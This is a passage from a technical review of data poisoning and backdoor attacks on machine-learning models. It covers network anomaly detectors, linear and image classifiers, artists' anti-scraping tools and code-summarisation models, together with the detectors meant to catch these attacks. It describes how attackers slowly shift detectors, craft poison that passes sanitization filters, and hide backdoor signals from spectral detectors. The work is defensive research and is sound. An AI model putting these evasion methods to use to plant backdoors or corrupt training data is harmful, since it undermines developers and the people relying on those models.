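Rubinstein and colleagues warn that adding 30% would probably expose the poisoning. The gradual attack in the last row avoids this by starting small. They call it "boiling frog", after the folktale in which a frog fails to notice slowly heating water. Each week's chaff is only slightly more variable than what the detector already accepts, so most of it enters the next week's training data, and the retrained detector then accepts more. The operator's rule of removing flagged traffic offers little protection, because the rule relies on the poisoned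 detector to flag it.

The 2009 paper tested gradual poisoning on simulated traffic that stayed statistically the same from week to week. Real traffic from Abilene changed so much over six months that PCA did not work consistently even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that stable traffic should be the easy case for the detector, so failure there is strong evidence of a weakness. But because the simulated traffic was stable, the simulation can't show how gradual poisoning compares with the ordinary changes in a real network.

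### A detector that resists outliers

Allowing more than four directions in the normal subspace did not help. Rubinstein and colleagues instead changed how the detector measures variation. PCA uses variance, which squares each point's distance from the mean and so gives extreme points a lot of influence. Their detector, ANTIDOTE, uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the points' distances from their median.

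For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the 5 to 500 raises the standard deviation to about 222 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. An attacker who controls a single value can move the variance as far as they like, but needs to control about half the values to do the same to the median absolute deviation. No simple formula gives the directions in which the median absolute deviation is largest, so ANTIDOTE searches for them over a grid of angles. It also centres the data on a median and sets its alarm threshold using a distribution that allows for more extreme residuals. The original threshold assumed a normal distribution, which badly underestimated the spread of the residuals.

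In one illustration with 35% poisoning, the main direction found by PCA turned sharply towards the target route, while ANTIDOTE's moved much less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that moderate poisoning brought PCA's AUROC close to 0.5, the level of a random detector, while ANTIDOTE kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. It also rejected more of the chaff and protected nearly every route. Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as PCA.

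Later researchers also tried replacing PCA with neural networks. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* tested an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. Traffic that it reconstructs poorly is treated as suspicious. Contaminated training data harmed the retrained autoencoder less than it harmed PCA, but the underlying problem remains because both detectors still learn from traffic they have accepted.

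### How far can an attacker move the centre?

We can calculate the effect of this feedback for a simpler detector. A centroid detector keeps a running average, called the centre, of the points it has accepted, and flags any new point more than a radius r away from it. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov derive the attacker's best strategy against it and show how the bounds on the attack's effect depend on how much of the data the attacker controls. A short calculation gives the form of these bounds.

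Suppose each accepted point moves the centre 1/n of the way towards itself, so the centre reflects roughly the last n points. An accepted point can be at most the radius r from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most r/n. If the attacker supplies every point, n points can move the centre by one radius and 5n points by five, with no limit on the total distance.

A detector that averages its entire history is harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. If it starts with n points, moving it five radii takes about 147n poisoned points. But it would also adapt very slowly to real changes in the traffic. Forgetting old data lets a detector keep up with those changes, but it also lets an attacker gradually move the detector with fewer poisoned points.

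In practice, clean traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Let v be the share of points that the attacker controls, and let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. On average, the poisoned points push the centre forward by v radii for every n points, and the clean points pull it back by (1 − v)D. The two effects balance when

D = v/(1 − v).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it by two radii, the attacker would need to control two thirds of the traffic.

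This limit holds only if the detector keeps learning from all the clean points. As the centre moves, clean points on the far side start to fall outside the radius. If the detector excludes flagged points from training, it loses the points that would pull the centre back hardest. In the extreme case, it rejects all clean traffic and learns only from the attacker, so the centre can again move without limit.

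A cap on false positives prevents this. Suppose the operator stops the detector from learning whenever it rejects more than a share α of clean points, and suppose all clean points lie within one radius of the original centre. The limit on the average movement is then

D ≤ [v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)].

For an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic, this comes to 0.06 radii if the cap is 1%, 0.11 if it is 5%, and 1.1 if it is 50%. With a tight cap, the attacker can shift the detector only slightly farther than if it never rejected clean points. However, the operator has to measure the false-positive rate on traffic known to be clean, and that sample goes out of date as the network changes.

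### Poisoning and natural drift

Networks change for innocent reasons, such as people adopting new services, universities connecting more machines, and engineers rerouting traffic around failures. Machine-learning researchers use the term "concept drift" for a change in the relationship or distribution that a model has learned. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019) describes poisoning as crafted samples that cause concept drift until the detector accepts a real attack as benign. If traffic on a route grows by 5% a week, its volume alone can't show whether new users or an attacker caused the growth.

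Ordinary events can distort a detector as poison does. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) found that PCA was hard to tune on the Abilene and Géant networks, and showed that routing outages can contaminate the normal subspace. Drift also undermines the conformal test that Esfandiari and colleagues proposed, which assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. That assumption is false for a stream that changes over time, even if nobody has poisoned it.

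The standard way to detect a small, lasting change is a cumulative-sum test, which adds up weak evidence over time. With P for the distribution before the change and Q for the one after it, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log₂[Q(xₜ)/P(xₜ)]).

The test raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h. Before the change, the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the change, the total climbs by an average of KL(Q‖P) bits per measurement, so it reaches h after roughly h/KL(Q‖P) measurements. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection of real changes.

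The table gives approximate average delays, assuming one independent, normally distributed measurement every five minutes and each test tuned to the size of the shift.

| Lasting shift in the average | Delay with one false alarm a year | Delay with one false alarm a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.6 hours | 1 hour |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 3.7 days | 1.2 days |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 10.9 days | 2.3 days |

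The delay hardly matters for the large shift. To detect the smallest, an operator who accepts only one false alarm a year has to wait almost eleven days, longer than the week between retrainings. If the operator updates P at each retraining, the detector can learn the shift before the test has enough data to flag it. Real measurements taken five minutes apart are also correlated, so a test that assumes independence will raise more false alarms than planned.

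If P stays fixed, evidence can accumulate over many weeks, but legitimate growth will also cause an alarm. A cumulative-sum test can show that the stream has changed, but someone still has to find out why. The location of the change may help explain it. When Rubinstein and colleagues calculated the best strategy for an attacker who could add chaff anywhere, their approximate solution put all of it on the route of the planned flood. An unexplained rise in variability on one route is therefore more suspicious than growth across the whole network. But a new service at one university could produce the same pattern, so such a rise is only a reason to investigate.

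### Hiding poison in connection records

More recent systems often use classifiers trained on labelled examples of benign and malicious traffic. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, planted backdoors in such classifiers without changing any labels. They added a trigger, a short sequence of network connections, to benign training examples so that the classifier would accept malicious traffic containing the same sequence as benign.

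Their main experiments used recorded traffic from Neris, a botnet (a network of machines under an attacker's control). Each example summarised one machine's connections to one port over 30 seconds. With 0.1% of the training examples poisoned, a classifier based on decision trees labelled up to 70% of the malicious examples carrying the trigger as benign. With 1% poisoned, the figure reached 95%. Accuracy on clean traffic barely changed. Poisoning was much less effective against a neural network that used features learned by an autoencoder, succeeding 7% of the time when 1% of the training examples were poisoned and 63% of the time when 10% were.

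Severi and colleagues tested whether a defender could find the poisoned examples with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats examples that are separated from the rest after few splits as anomalies. They trained it on clean examples amounting to 10% of the training set, then applied it to data with a poisoning rate of 1%. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged examples are really poisoned as the detector catches more of them, was between 0.045 and 0.099. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score the poisoned share of the examples tested. If that share was 1%, the isolation forest ranked poisoned examples better than chance, but far too poorly to identify them reliably.

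The results were worse at the chosen threshold, where the F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, was between 0.012 and 0.019. Flagging every example would score about 0.02 if 1% were poisoned. Severi and colleagues had designed a version of the trigger to blend in with the surrounding connections, but it was not consistently harder to detect. In one comparison, it scored 0.078 on the precision–recall measure, against 0.056 for the original. The failure of one standard detector on one attack doesn't show that the poison left no usable pattern, especially since the defender in this test didn't look for repeated sequences of connections.

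They also compared the clean and poisoned datasets as a whole, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This starts with the average of the two distributions, M = ½(P + Q), and calculates

JS(P, Q) = √(½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)).

Unlike KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon distance is symmetric and always finite, ranging from 0 to 1 when measured in bits. Severi and colleagues calculated it for each field in the connection records, such as port or number of bytes, and averaged the results. At a poisoning rate of 1%, all three versions of their trigger gave distances below 0.24, the distance between the clean training data and the clean test data.

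This comparison is weaker evidence of stealth than it appears. If 1% of the records are poisoned, the distance between the clean and poisoned sets can't exceed about 0.07, even if the poisoned records look nothing like the clean ones. At least 11% of the records would have to be poisoned for the distance to reach 0.24. Severi and colleagues count poisoned examples, each of which may group several connections, so the share of poisoned records could differ from 1%, but a low distance still mostly reflects how little poison there was. The 0.24 baseline is also high, given that the distance between the clean source and pure noise in the four-symbol example is only about 0.25. Ordinary variation between two periods of traffic can be large enough to hide a small amount of poison from any comparison of overall distributions.

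## Data computed to spoil a classifier

An attacker who knows how a system learns can use optimisation to search for the training data that makes the model least accurate. Researchers have attacked linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, by adding a few examples to the training set. They have attacked image classifiers by slightly altering every training image. The first versions of both attacks were easy to detect, because the added examples lay far from genuine data and the altered images were unusually easy to learn.

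### How an attacker computes poison

Suppose the attacker adds a set S of poisoned examples to clean data, and the defender trains on the mixture by choosing the parameters w with the lowest loss L. The attacker wants those parameters to do badly on some other data V:

maximise L(V, w*) over S, where w* minimises L(clean data and S, w).

This is a two-level optimisation problem, because the defender's minimisation is nested inside the attacker's maximisation. It is usually intractable to solve exactly, so attackers calculate how the trained parameters would change if one poisoned example moved slightly, move the example in the direction that most increases the loss on V, and repeat.

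A small example shows where this search tends to lead. Let 25 examples sit at x = 1 with the label +1 and 25 at x = −1 with the label −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of wx. Least squares gives w = Σxy/Σx² = 50/50 = 1, and every prediction is right. If the attacker adds m examples at x = a, all labelled −1, the weight becomes

w = (50 − ma)/(50 + ma²).

Once ma exceeds 50, w is negative and every prediction is wrong. The attacker could use 51 examples at x = 1, 26 at x = 2, or a single example at x = 51. Someone who can add only a few examples will therefore place them at large values of x, and the optimisation problem has no penalty or constraint to prevent this.

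Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, illustrated this with two clouds of 25 points each and one poisoned point, which the attacker could place anywhere inside a square. The classifier's loss kept rising as the point moved away from the genuine data, so the attacker's search ended at the edge of the square. That one point shifted the boundary between the classes considerably, but it was also quite unlike the genuine points with the same label.

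### Filtering by distance

Paudice and colleagues' defence relies on a small, hand-checked set of trusted examples. For each class, the filter measures how far a new example lies from its fifth-nearest neighbour among the trusted examples. It removes the new example if that distance is greater than the corresponding distance for, say, 99% of the trusted ones. The filter uses distance in place of surprise, which would require an estimate of the clean distribution. Such an estimate is hard to obtain when the data has hundreds of features and only a few hundred examples.

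They tried the filter on Spambase, a collection of emails that records which of 54 terms each email contains, and on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from the MNIST collection. The spam classifier had 200 clean training examples and 200 trusted ones, and the digit classifier had 800 of each. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm. The table gives each classifier's error rate on test examples, with the filter set to keep 99% of trusted examples.

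| Poison added, relative to clean training data | Spam, no filter | Spam, filtered | Digits, no filter | Digits, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| 15% | 18.5% | 11.4% | 29.6% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

With the filter, the spam classifier had the same error at every poisoning rate, which suggests that the filter removed essentially all the computed examples. On the digits, the filter prevented most of the damage, but the error still nearly doubled. A filter that estimated local density instead of distance did best on the emails and worst on the digits. Paudice and colleagues attribute the poor result on the digits to the difficulty of estimating density with 784 pixels per image.

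Label flipping, a cruder attack that changes only the labels of genuine examples, withstood filtering better. With 20% poison on Spambase, it raised the error to 18.0%, slightly less than the computed attack did. Filtering brought the error down only to 14.9%, so label flipping did more harm than the computed attack once the filter was in place. A mislabelled email is still an ordinary email, so it tends to lie closer to the genuine examples of its new class than a computed one does. Paudice and colleagues concluded that attack designers should account for detectability, which in practice means adding the filter's rules to the optimisation problem.

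### A limit on every possible attack

A filter that stops known attacks may fail against new ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for a limit on the damage that any attack could do to a defender who removes outliers and then trains on the rest. They studied two filters together. The sphere filter removes examples that are too far from the centre of their class. The slab filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line through the centres of the two classes.

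To see how the limit works, take any model θ and suppose there are ε times as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Poison can add the most to this model's loss if all of it sits at the point that θ fits worst, among those the filter allows. The total is then

U(θ) = average clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ at any allowed point).

The trained model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so its total loss cannot exceed U(θ), whatever the attacker does. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed U(θ) either. This holds for every θ, so the certified bound is the lowest value of U that the defender can find.

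The example with 50 clean points can use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθx), as Steinhardt and colleagues did. This loss is at least 1 for any misclassified point. The model θ = 1 has no loss on the clean data. If the filter rejects every point with |x| > 2, the worst allowed point is x = 2 with the label −1, and its loss is 3. With 3% poison, U = 0.03 × 3 = 0.09, so no attack can make the classifier misclassify more than 9% of the clean points. If the filter allows anything up to x = 50, the lowest value of U over all θ is 1.03, which gives no guarantee because the misclassified fraction can't exceed 1 anyway.

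The search for the lowest U also produces an attack. At each step it finds the worst allowed point for the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss there. The points it collects are a working poison, and comparing the damage they do with the bound shows how tight the bound is. For image data, the damage nearly reached the bound. The bound assumes that the training set is large enough for training loss to predict test loss, that the filter does not remove clean data the model needs, and that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), which excludes deep networks. Because the calculation requires clean data, it can be used to compare filters at the design stage but cannot certify a system already trained on suspect data.

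Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the defender knew the true class centres. On the digits 1 and 7, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the certified limit was 7%. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs encoded by a neural network, the highest error was also 4% and the certified limit was 10%. But on IMDB film reviews, classified as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

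Much of the difference comes from the number of features. The reviews have 89,527, one for each distinct word, and most are of little use in predicting whether the reviewer liked the film. Each irrelevant feature still adds to the distance between a genuine review and the centre of its class. With 10,000 independent features that each have a standard deviation of 1, a typical example lies about 100 units from the centre, so the sphere's radius must be at least that large to keep it. An attacker can move a poisoned example the same 100 units from the centre by changing only the few features that matter. The slab filter blocks this along one line, but an attacker can mislead a classifier with tens of thousands of weights in many other directions.

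### When the filter learns from poisoned data

Real defenders don't know the true centres. If they estimate them from the data they are trying to clean, the attacker can move the filter as well as the model. Suppose poisoned examples make up a share v of one class and all lie together at distance x from its true centre. They pull the estimated centre vx towards themselves, so they are only (1 − v)x away from it, and a sphere of radius r lets them in as long as

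x ≤ r/(1 − v).

If the two classes are equally large and all the poison goes into one of them, 3% poison extends the attacker's reach by 6%, and 30% extends it by 60%. The slab filter can do worse, because moving a centre also rotates the line along which the filter measures distance. Poisoned examples can then lie far outside the original limits without being far from the centre along the new line.

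When the defence estimated its centres from the poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues used 30% poison to raise the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify that both datasets were safe. The defence was vulnerable because, like the network detectors in the previous section, it learned what was normal from data that an attacker could influence. Paudice and colleagues' defence avoids this weakness by using trusted examples, provided those examples are trustworthy.

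### Poison that satisfies the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang added the filters to the attacker's optimisation problem as constraints. They tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The first two were the sphere and slab filters. The third removed examples that the trained model fitted badly, the fourth removed examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, and the fifth removed examples with a large residual outside the data's main directions of variation, as the PCA-based network detector did.

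None of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters, but the new ones did. With 3% poison, error rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier trained on emails from the company Enron, and from 12% to 29% for the IMDB classifier. On Dogfish it rose from 1% to 8%, while on the digits it barely changed, as expected from the certified bounds. The number of features relative to examples again seems to matter. The Enron data has more distinct words than emails, whereas the digit data has about 17 images for every pixel.

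Koh and colleagues found that the filters failed for two general reasons. Some depend heavily on individual examples. A filter that looks for isolated points, for instance, will miss a group of poisoned examples close together, because each has the others as neighbours. The sphere and slab filters are harder to influence with 3% poison, but this also makes their limits predictable, so the optimisation can stay within them. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for a two-class linear classifier and a fixed convex region of allowed points, an attacker can achieve any result possible with many different poisoned examples by using copies of just two.

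Clustering would not help an attacker against Paudice and colleagues' filter, which compares each example only with trusted ones, so a tight group of poison far from them would still stand out. The tests by Koh and colleagues also favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Their poisoned texts are lists of word counts, which pass a filter that checks only word counts but may not correspond to any grammatical sentence. Steinhardt and colleagues had suggested adding a language model to the filter for text. This would test word order, much as checking the order of symbols exposed the repeated block AAAABBCD that symbol counts had missed.

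### Unlearnable examples

Some people poison their images to protect them. They create unlearnable examples, which are pictures altered slightly, typically by no more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels in any pixel, so that a network trained on them performs badly on ordinary pictures. The method requires altering essentially the whole training set. A developer who tests the network on held-out altered images will see high accuracy and discover the problem only after running the network on clean images.

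The alterations work by giving the network something easier to learn than the subject of the picture. If every photograph of a cat contains the same faint pattern and every photograph of a dog contains another, the network can label both correctly without learning anything about cats or dogs. Some methods use one pattern per class, and others compute a separate alteration for each image.

Outlier removal does not help here, because every image is altered and there is no clean majority for the poisoned images to differ from. The high poisoning rate does help the defender in another way, since no clean data dilutes the evidence in the dataset as a whole. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2024), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, therefore test whole datasets rather than single images.

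Their main test trains a very simple model, either a linear classifier or a two-layer neural network, on the suspect dataset and flags the dataset if the model gets more than 70% of its training labels right. Both models learn by minimising the cross-entropy of the labels, so the test in effect measures how much uncertainty about the labels remains when a simple model predicts them from the pixels. A lot remains with ordinary photographs, while a planted pattern removes nearly all of it.

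For one type of alteration, Zhu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. Each class has its own random pattern, which adds or subtracts a fixed amount ε at each of the d pixel values. The classifier multiplies an image by each class's pattern, value by value, and adds up the results. The matching pattern contributes ε² at every position, or dε² in total. The picture itself and the other patterns contribute terms with random signs that mostly cancel, so their total grows only as √d, and in a large enough image the matching pattern wins. With N images, C classes and pixel values between 0 and 1, the probability that the classes are separable is at least

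1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

This guarantee is loose. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, with 3,072 values per image. For an ε of 8/255, the formula gives a large negative number, so it guarantees nothing. It turns positive only when images have about 250,000 values, or roughly 290 by 290 pixels in colour. Yet when Zhu and colleagues applied the classifier to CIFAR10 with these patterns, it labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly.

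The next table shows their results on CIFAR10 for four methods. Region-16 divides each image into 16 regions and shifts all the values in a region by the same amount, which depends on the image's class. Err-min computes the changes that make each image easiest to learn, and Err-max computes the changes that make it hardest. RobustEM is designed to remain effective under adversarial training, in which the developer trains on deliberately difficult versions of each image. The first two columns give the simple models' accuracy on the training labels, and the last two give a full-size network's accuracy on clean test images, with and without the defence described below.

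| Training images | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Full network, no defence | Full network, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5% | 57.3% | not given | not given |
| Region-16 | 99.9% | 100% | 19.9% | 93.5% |
| Err-min | 100% | 99.8% | 10.1% | 88.0% |
| Err-max | 82.5% | 97.5% | 7.2% | 61.2% |
| RobustEM | 78.5% | 99.4% | 25.3% | 79.3% |

The linear classifier and the two-layer network both score above 70% on all four altered datasets and below 70% on the clean one. With 100 classes instead of 10, the linear classifier reached only 37% on Err-max and 40% on RobustEM, little above its 32% on clean images, but the two-layer network still scored at least 83%, against 27% on clean images. RobustEM is the least linearly separable of the four but still does serious damage, so a pattern can distract a network without being simple enough for a linear classifier, though this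 one was simple enough for the two-layer network. A three-layer network would not work as a test because it also fits clean images too well.

Weakening the pattern makes it only gradually harder to detect. When Zhu and colleagues limited Region-16 to 2 brightness levels instead of 8, the linear classifier still got 89% of the labels right. Their second test, which trains a full-size network on images made much darker or brighter and then checks it on images with normal brightness, also separated clean from altered data. With darkened images, accuracy was 49% when the dataset was clean and above 97% when it was fully altered. Altering fewer of the images hides the poisoning better. Accuracy was 73% to 79% with 60% of the images altered and 52% to 71% with 20%, so a threshold of 70% misses most of the lightly poisoned datasets. But altering so few images defeats the purpose, because the network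 still has plenty of clean ones to learn from.

The fixed threshold is the weak point of both tests. At 70%, the two-layer test missed one poisoned dataset and raised no false alarms on the three clean ones, but with so few clean datasets, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 63%. All three clean datasets were also difficult for simple models. A linear classifier can tell the digits 1 and 7 apart more than 99% of the time without any poison, so the test would flag that dataset too. The right threshold depends on how hard the clean task should be, which a defender can judge only by comparison with similar data known to be clean.

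Zhu and colleagues propose a defence that follows from the test. If a network fails because it learns an easy pattern, the developer can make that pattern harder to use. They first add to each image a little noise computed to confuse a two-layer network, then train the full network on images with random crops, reflections, colour changes and conversions to grey. With these random changes alone, the two-layer network's accuracy on the training labels fell to about 27% on clean, Err-min and RobustEM images, so the simple test could no longer tell the three apart. The complete defence did better than adversarial training on Region-16 and Err-min, slightly worse on RobustEM, and much worse on Err-max, where adversarial training reached 85%. Zhu and colleagues call for more sophisticated unlearnable examples that would resist both the tests and the defence.

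### Glaze, Nightshade and LightShed

Artists use related tools against image generators, which learn from pictures and their captions. Glaze makes it harder for a generator to extract an artist's style (University of Cambridge, 2025), while Nightshade goes further and teaches it false associations. According to *GLEAN* (2024), a study of how to remove the alterations these tools make, a Nightshade image still appears to match its caption, but a model extracts features from it that differ significantly from those the caption would suggest.

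*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects and removes these alterations. The University of Cambridge reports that the system identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) classes LightShed as an entropy-based detector. LightShed encodes the picture in a way that suppresses its subject and amplifies any regular alteration, then reconstructs the alteration. It uses this reconstruction to score the picture, and subtracts the reconstruction from the picture to produce a clean copy. Isolating the alteration matters because a faint pattern barely changes the entropy of a detailed picture, even though the pattern itself may be highly regular.

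LightShed learned from publicly available examples of altered images. A defender with a copy of the poisoning tool can produce as many poisoned samples as they need, which puts them in a much stronger position than one who knows only the clean distribution. The reported accuracy therefore applies to known tools and is little evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar alteration. False alarms matter little here, because a company assembling a training set can lose a few clean images without much harm.

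*Nightshade* (2023) points out that a filter for poisoned images would have to process millions or billions of images, and that even if it worked, artists would still get what they wanted, because developers would leave the flagged images out of training. This is a good answer to a system that only detects poisoned images, but it fails against one that also restores them, since developers can then train on them. For this reason, TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes the protection as "a false sense of protection".

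The Glaze team responded to two removal methods by releasing version 2.1, which they said was more resistant, and pointed out that both methods reduced image quality. *GLEAN* then reported promising results in removing the alterations made by that version. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that general-purpose image models also threaten such protections, and the researchers informed the creators of the affected tools. An artist can't update pictures that other people have already downloaded, so each new removal method also works on everything published with the older versions.

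## Backdoor triggers and the traces they leave in a model

A backdoor trigger can be as small as one pixel. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, put a grey pixel near the bottom right of photographs of planes and labelled them as birds. They added 500 of these to the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. When new photographs of planes had the pixel, the trained network labelled about 90% of them as birds, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at about 92%. A person could mistake the pixel for a bit of cloud, and it would barely change most statistics of the image. But it produces a strong and unusual signal inside the trained network, which several detectors rely on.

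### How training amplifies a trigger

If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, two unrelated photographs lie about 20 units apart. A trigger that changes one pixel's three values by 0.5 each moves a photograph by less than 0.9. A test that treats all pixels alike will miss a shift this small amid the ordinary variation between photographs. Tran and colleagues' detector failed on raw pixels, even after they turned off the random flips and shifts normally used in training, which would have moved the trigger around.

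Training changes this because it depends on the labels. A plane labelled as a bird still has wings and a fuselage, which the network has learned from thousands of correctly labelled planes to associate with "plane". Only the pixel predicts the wrong label. Suppose the ordinary features favour "plane" over "bird" by 8 points in the network's final scores. The pixel must then contribute more than 8 points towards "bird" for the network to fit the poisoned example, so training strengthens the response to the pixel until it does. If genuine birds differ from one another by only a point or two in that direction, the poisoned images will be far from them.

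Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) offer a complementary explanation in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Recognising the trigger is a separate task from recognising birds, and the network can learn it as a shortcut that uses none of a bird's features. Nothing in ordinary training pushes the representations of poisoned images and clean bird images together.

### Spectral signatures

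Tran and colleagues' method looks for the direction in which the poisoned examples stand apart. It has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record their representations in a late layer.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their mean.
4. Find the top singular vector, which is the first direction that PCA would find.
5. Score each example by the square of its projection onto that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
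6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many examples from each label. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten labels, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean, for a false-positive rate of about 7%, but removing them barely affected the network's accuracy.

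The method works if the poison adds enough variation to determine the top direction. Let ε be the share of a label's examples that are poisoned, and Δ the difference between the mean representations of the poisoned and clean ones. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line between their means. If neither group's own variance exceeds σ² in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate them whenever

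‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Some threshold on the scores then catches all but a share ε of the poisoned examples and flags less than a share ε of the clean ones. With 5% poison, the means have to be about 11 standard deviations apart, which makes the variance along the line between them at least 5.7σ². That is more than the clean variance in any direction, so the top singular vector must point roughly along the line. The means have to be farther apart when the poison is rarer, ten times as far for a hundredth as much poison.

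This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For 500 poisoned images, it requires the means to be eight standard deviations apart. Judging from the detailed statistics that Tran and colleagues give for two attacks, the means were only about four and six standard deviations apart. The poison still raised the top singular value by 35% in one attack and 85% in the other, while the second-largest rose by 8% and 16%. When 500 images were poisoned, the method never left more than seven of them in the dataset.

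With 250 poisoned images, the method struggled most against weaker backdoors. In 12 of 18 attacks, the backdoor worked on more than 95% of triggered test images, and the method left at most one poisoned image. In the other six, the backdoor worked on 74% to 90%, and the method left between 1 and 57. It missed the most images when the backdoor was weakest, but retraining without the flagged images still cut that backdoor's success from 74.2% to 2%. A network trained on clean data makes the same mistake on 1.2% of the triggered test images. The conformal test of Esfandiari and colleagues also missed poison most often when the poison worked least well.

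Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", to make the clean examples more varied. The method still left no more than six poisoned images in any test. However, each of these attacks used a single trigger and a single wrong label, and the attacker did not try to hide the resulting signal.

### Attacks that suppress the signal

Qi and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data could remove this separation. Their attacks leave the correct label on some images that contain the trigger. The network then can't fit the data using the trigger alone, and has to combine it with the ordinary features of the picture. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker later uses, so the poisoned images are less likely to form a cluster.

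They compared these attacks with six existing ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 mislabelled images per attack. The table includes three of the existing attacks. BadNets stamps a small patch on the image, Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and TaCT plants a trigger that works only on images from certain classes. SPECTRE is a later detector that also analyses representations, but it uses statistics that are less sensitive to outliers.

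| Attack | Success with no defence | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Success after retraining | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 96.4% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adapted Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 62.0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adapted patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 93.1% | 0% | 94.8% |

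SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from all six existing attacks, but almost none from the adapted ones. Two other detectors that look for clusters in the representations, Activation Clustering and SCAn, removed none of the adapted poison.

At least for the blended trigger, hiding the signal made the attack less effective. With no correctly labelled triggered images, the attack succeeded 89% of the time and SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison. With 150 such images, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time and SPECTRE removed 6.9%. With 450, SPECTRE found nothing, but the attack worked only 56.5% of the time. Using more poison made the attack easier to detect again. At 1,000 mislabelled images, the trigger was common enough for the network to learn a strong response to it despite the correctly labelled ones, and the detectors regained much of their ability to find it.

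Qi and colleagues still found a difference between the distributions of poisoned and clean images when they used the true labels to find the best boundary between the two groups, though it was much smaller than with the ordinary attacks. A defender doesn't have those labels, so this result shows a limit on the attack's success but doesn't provide a working detector. They leave open whether someone who controls only the data could remove the difference completely.

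### Tuning the method for code

The table also shows that spectral signatures removed 63% of the TaCT poison, which made no difference to the attack. They removed 63.5% of the poison from ISSBA, an attack that varies its trigger from image to image, and retraining then reduced that attack's success rate to 1.1%. The share of poison removed is evidently a poor guide to whether the backdoor survives.

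Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, found the same problem in models that summarise programs. The poisoned examples contained renamed variables or code that did nothing, and their summaries all said that the function loaded safely from disk. Some triggers were fixed, some came from a grammar that generated variants, and some adapted to the surrounding code. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

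Defenders of code models usually score examples on the top ten singular vectors instead of one, and remove 1.5 times the assumed poisoning rate. Le and colleagues compared this default with 28 other combinations of settings in nine attack scenarios. Attack success after the defence was lower with the best combination in five of them:

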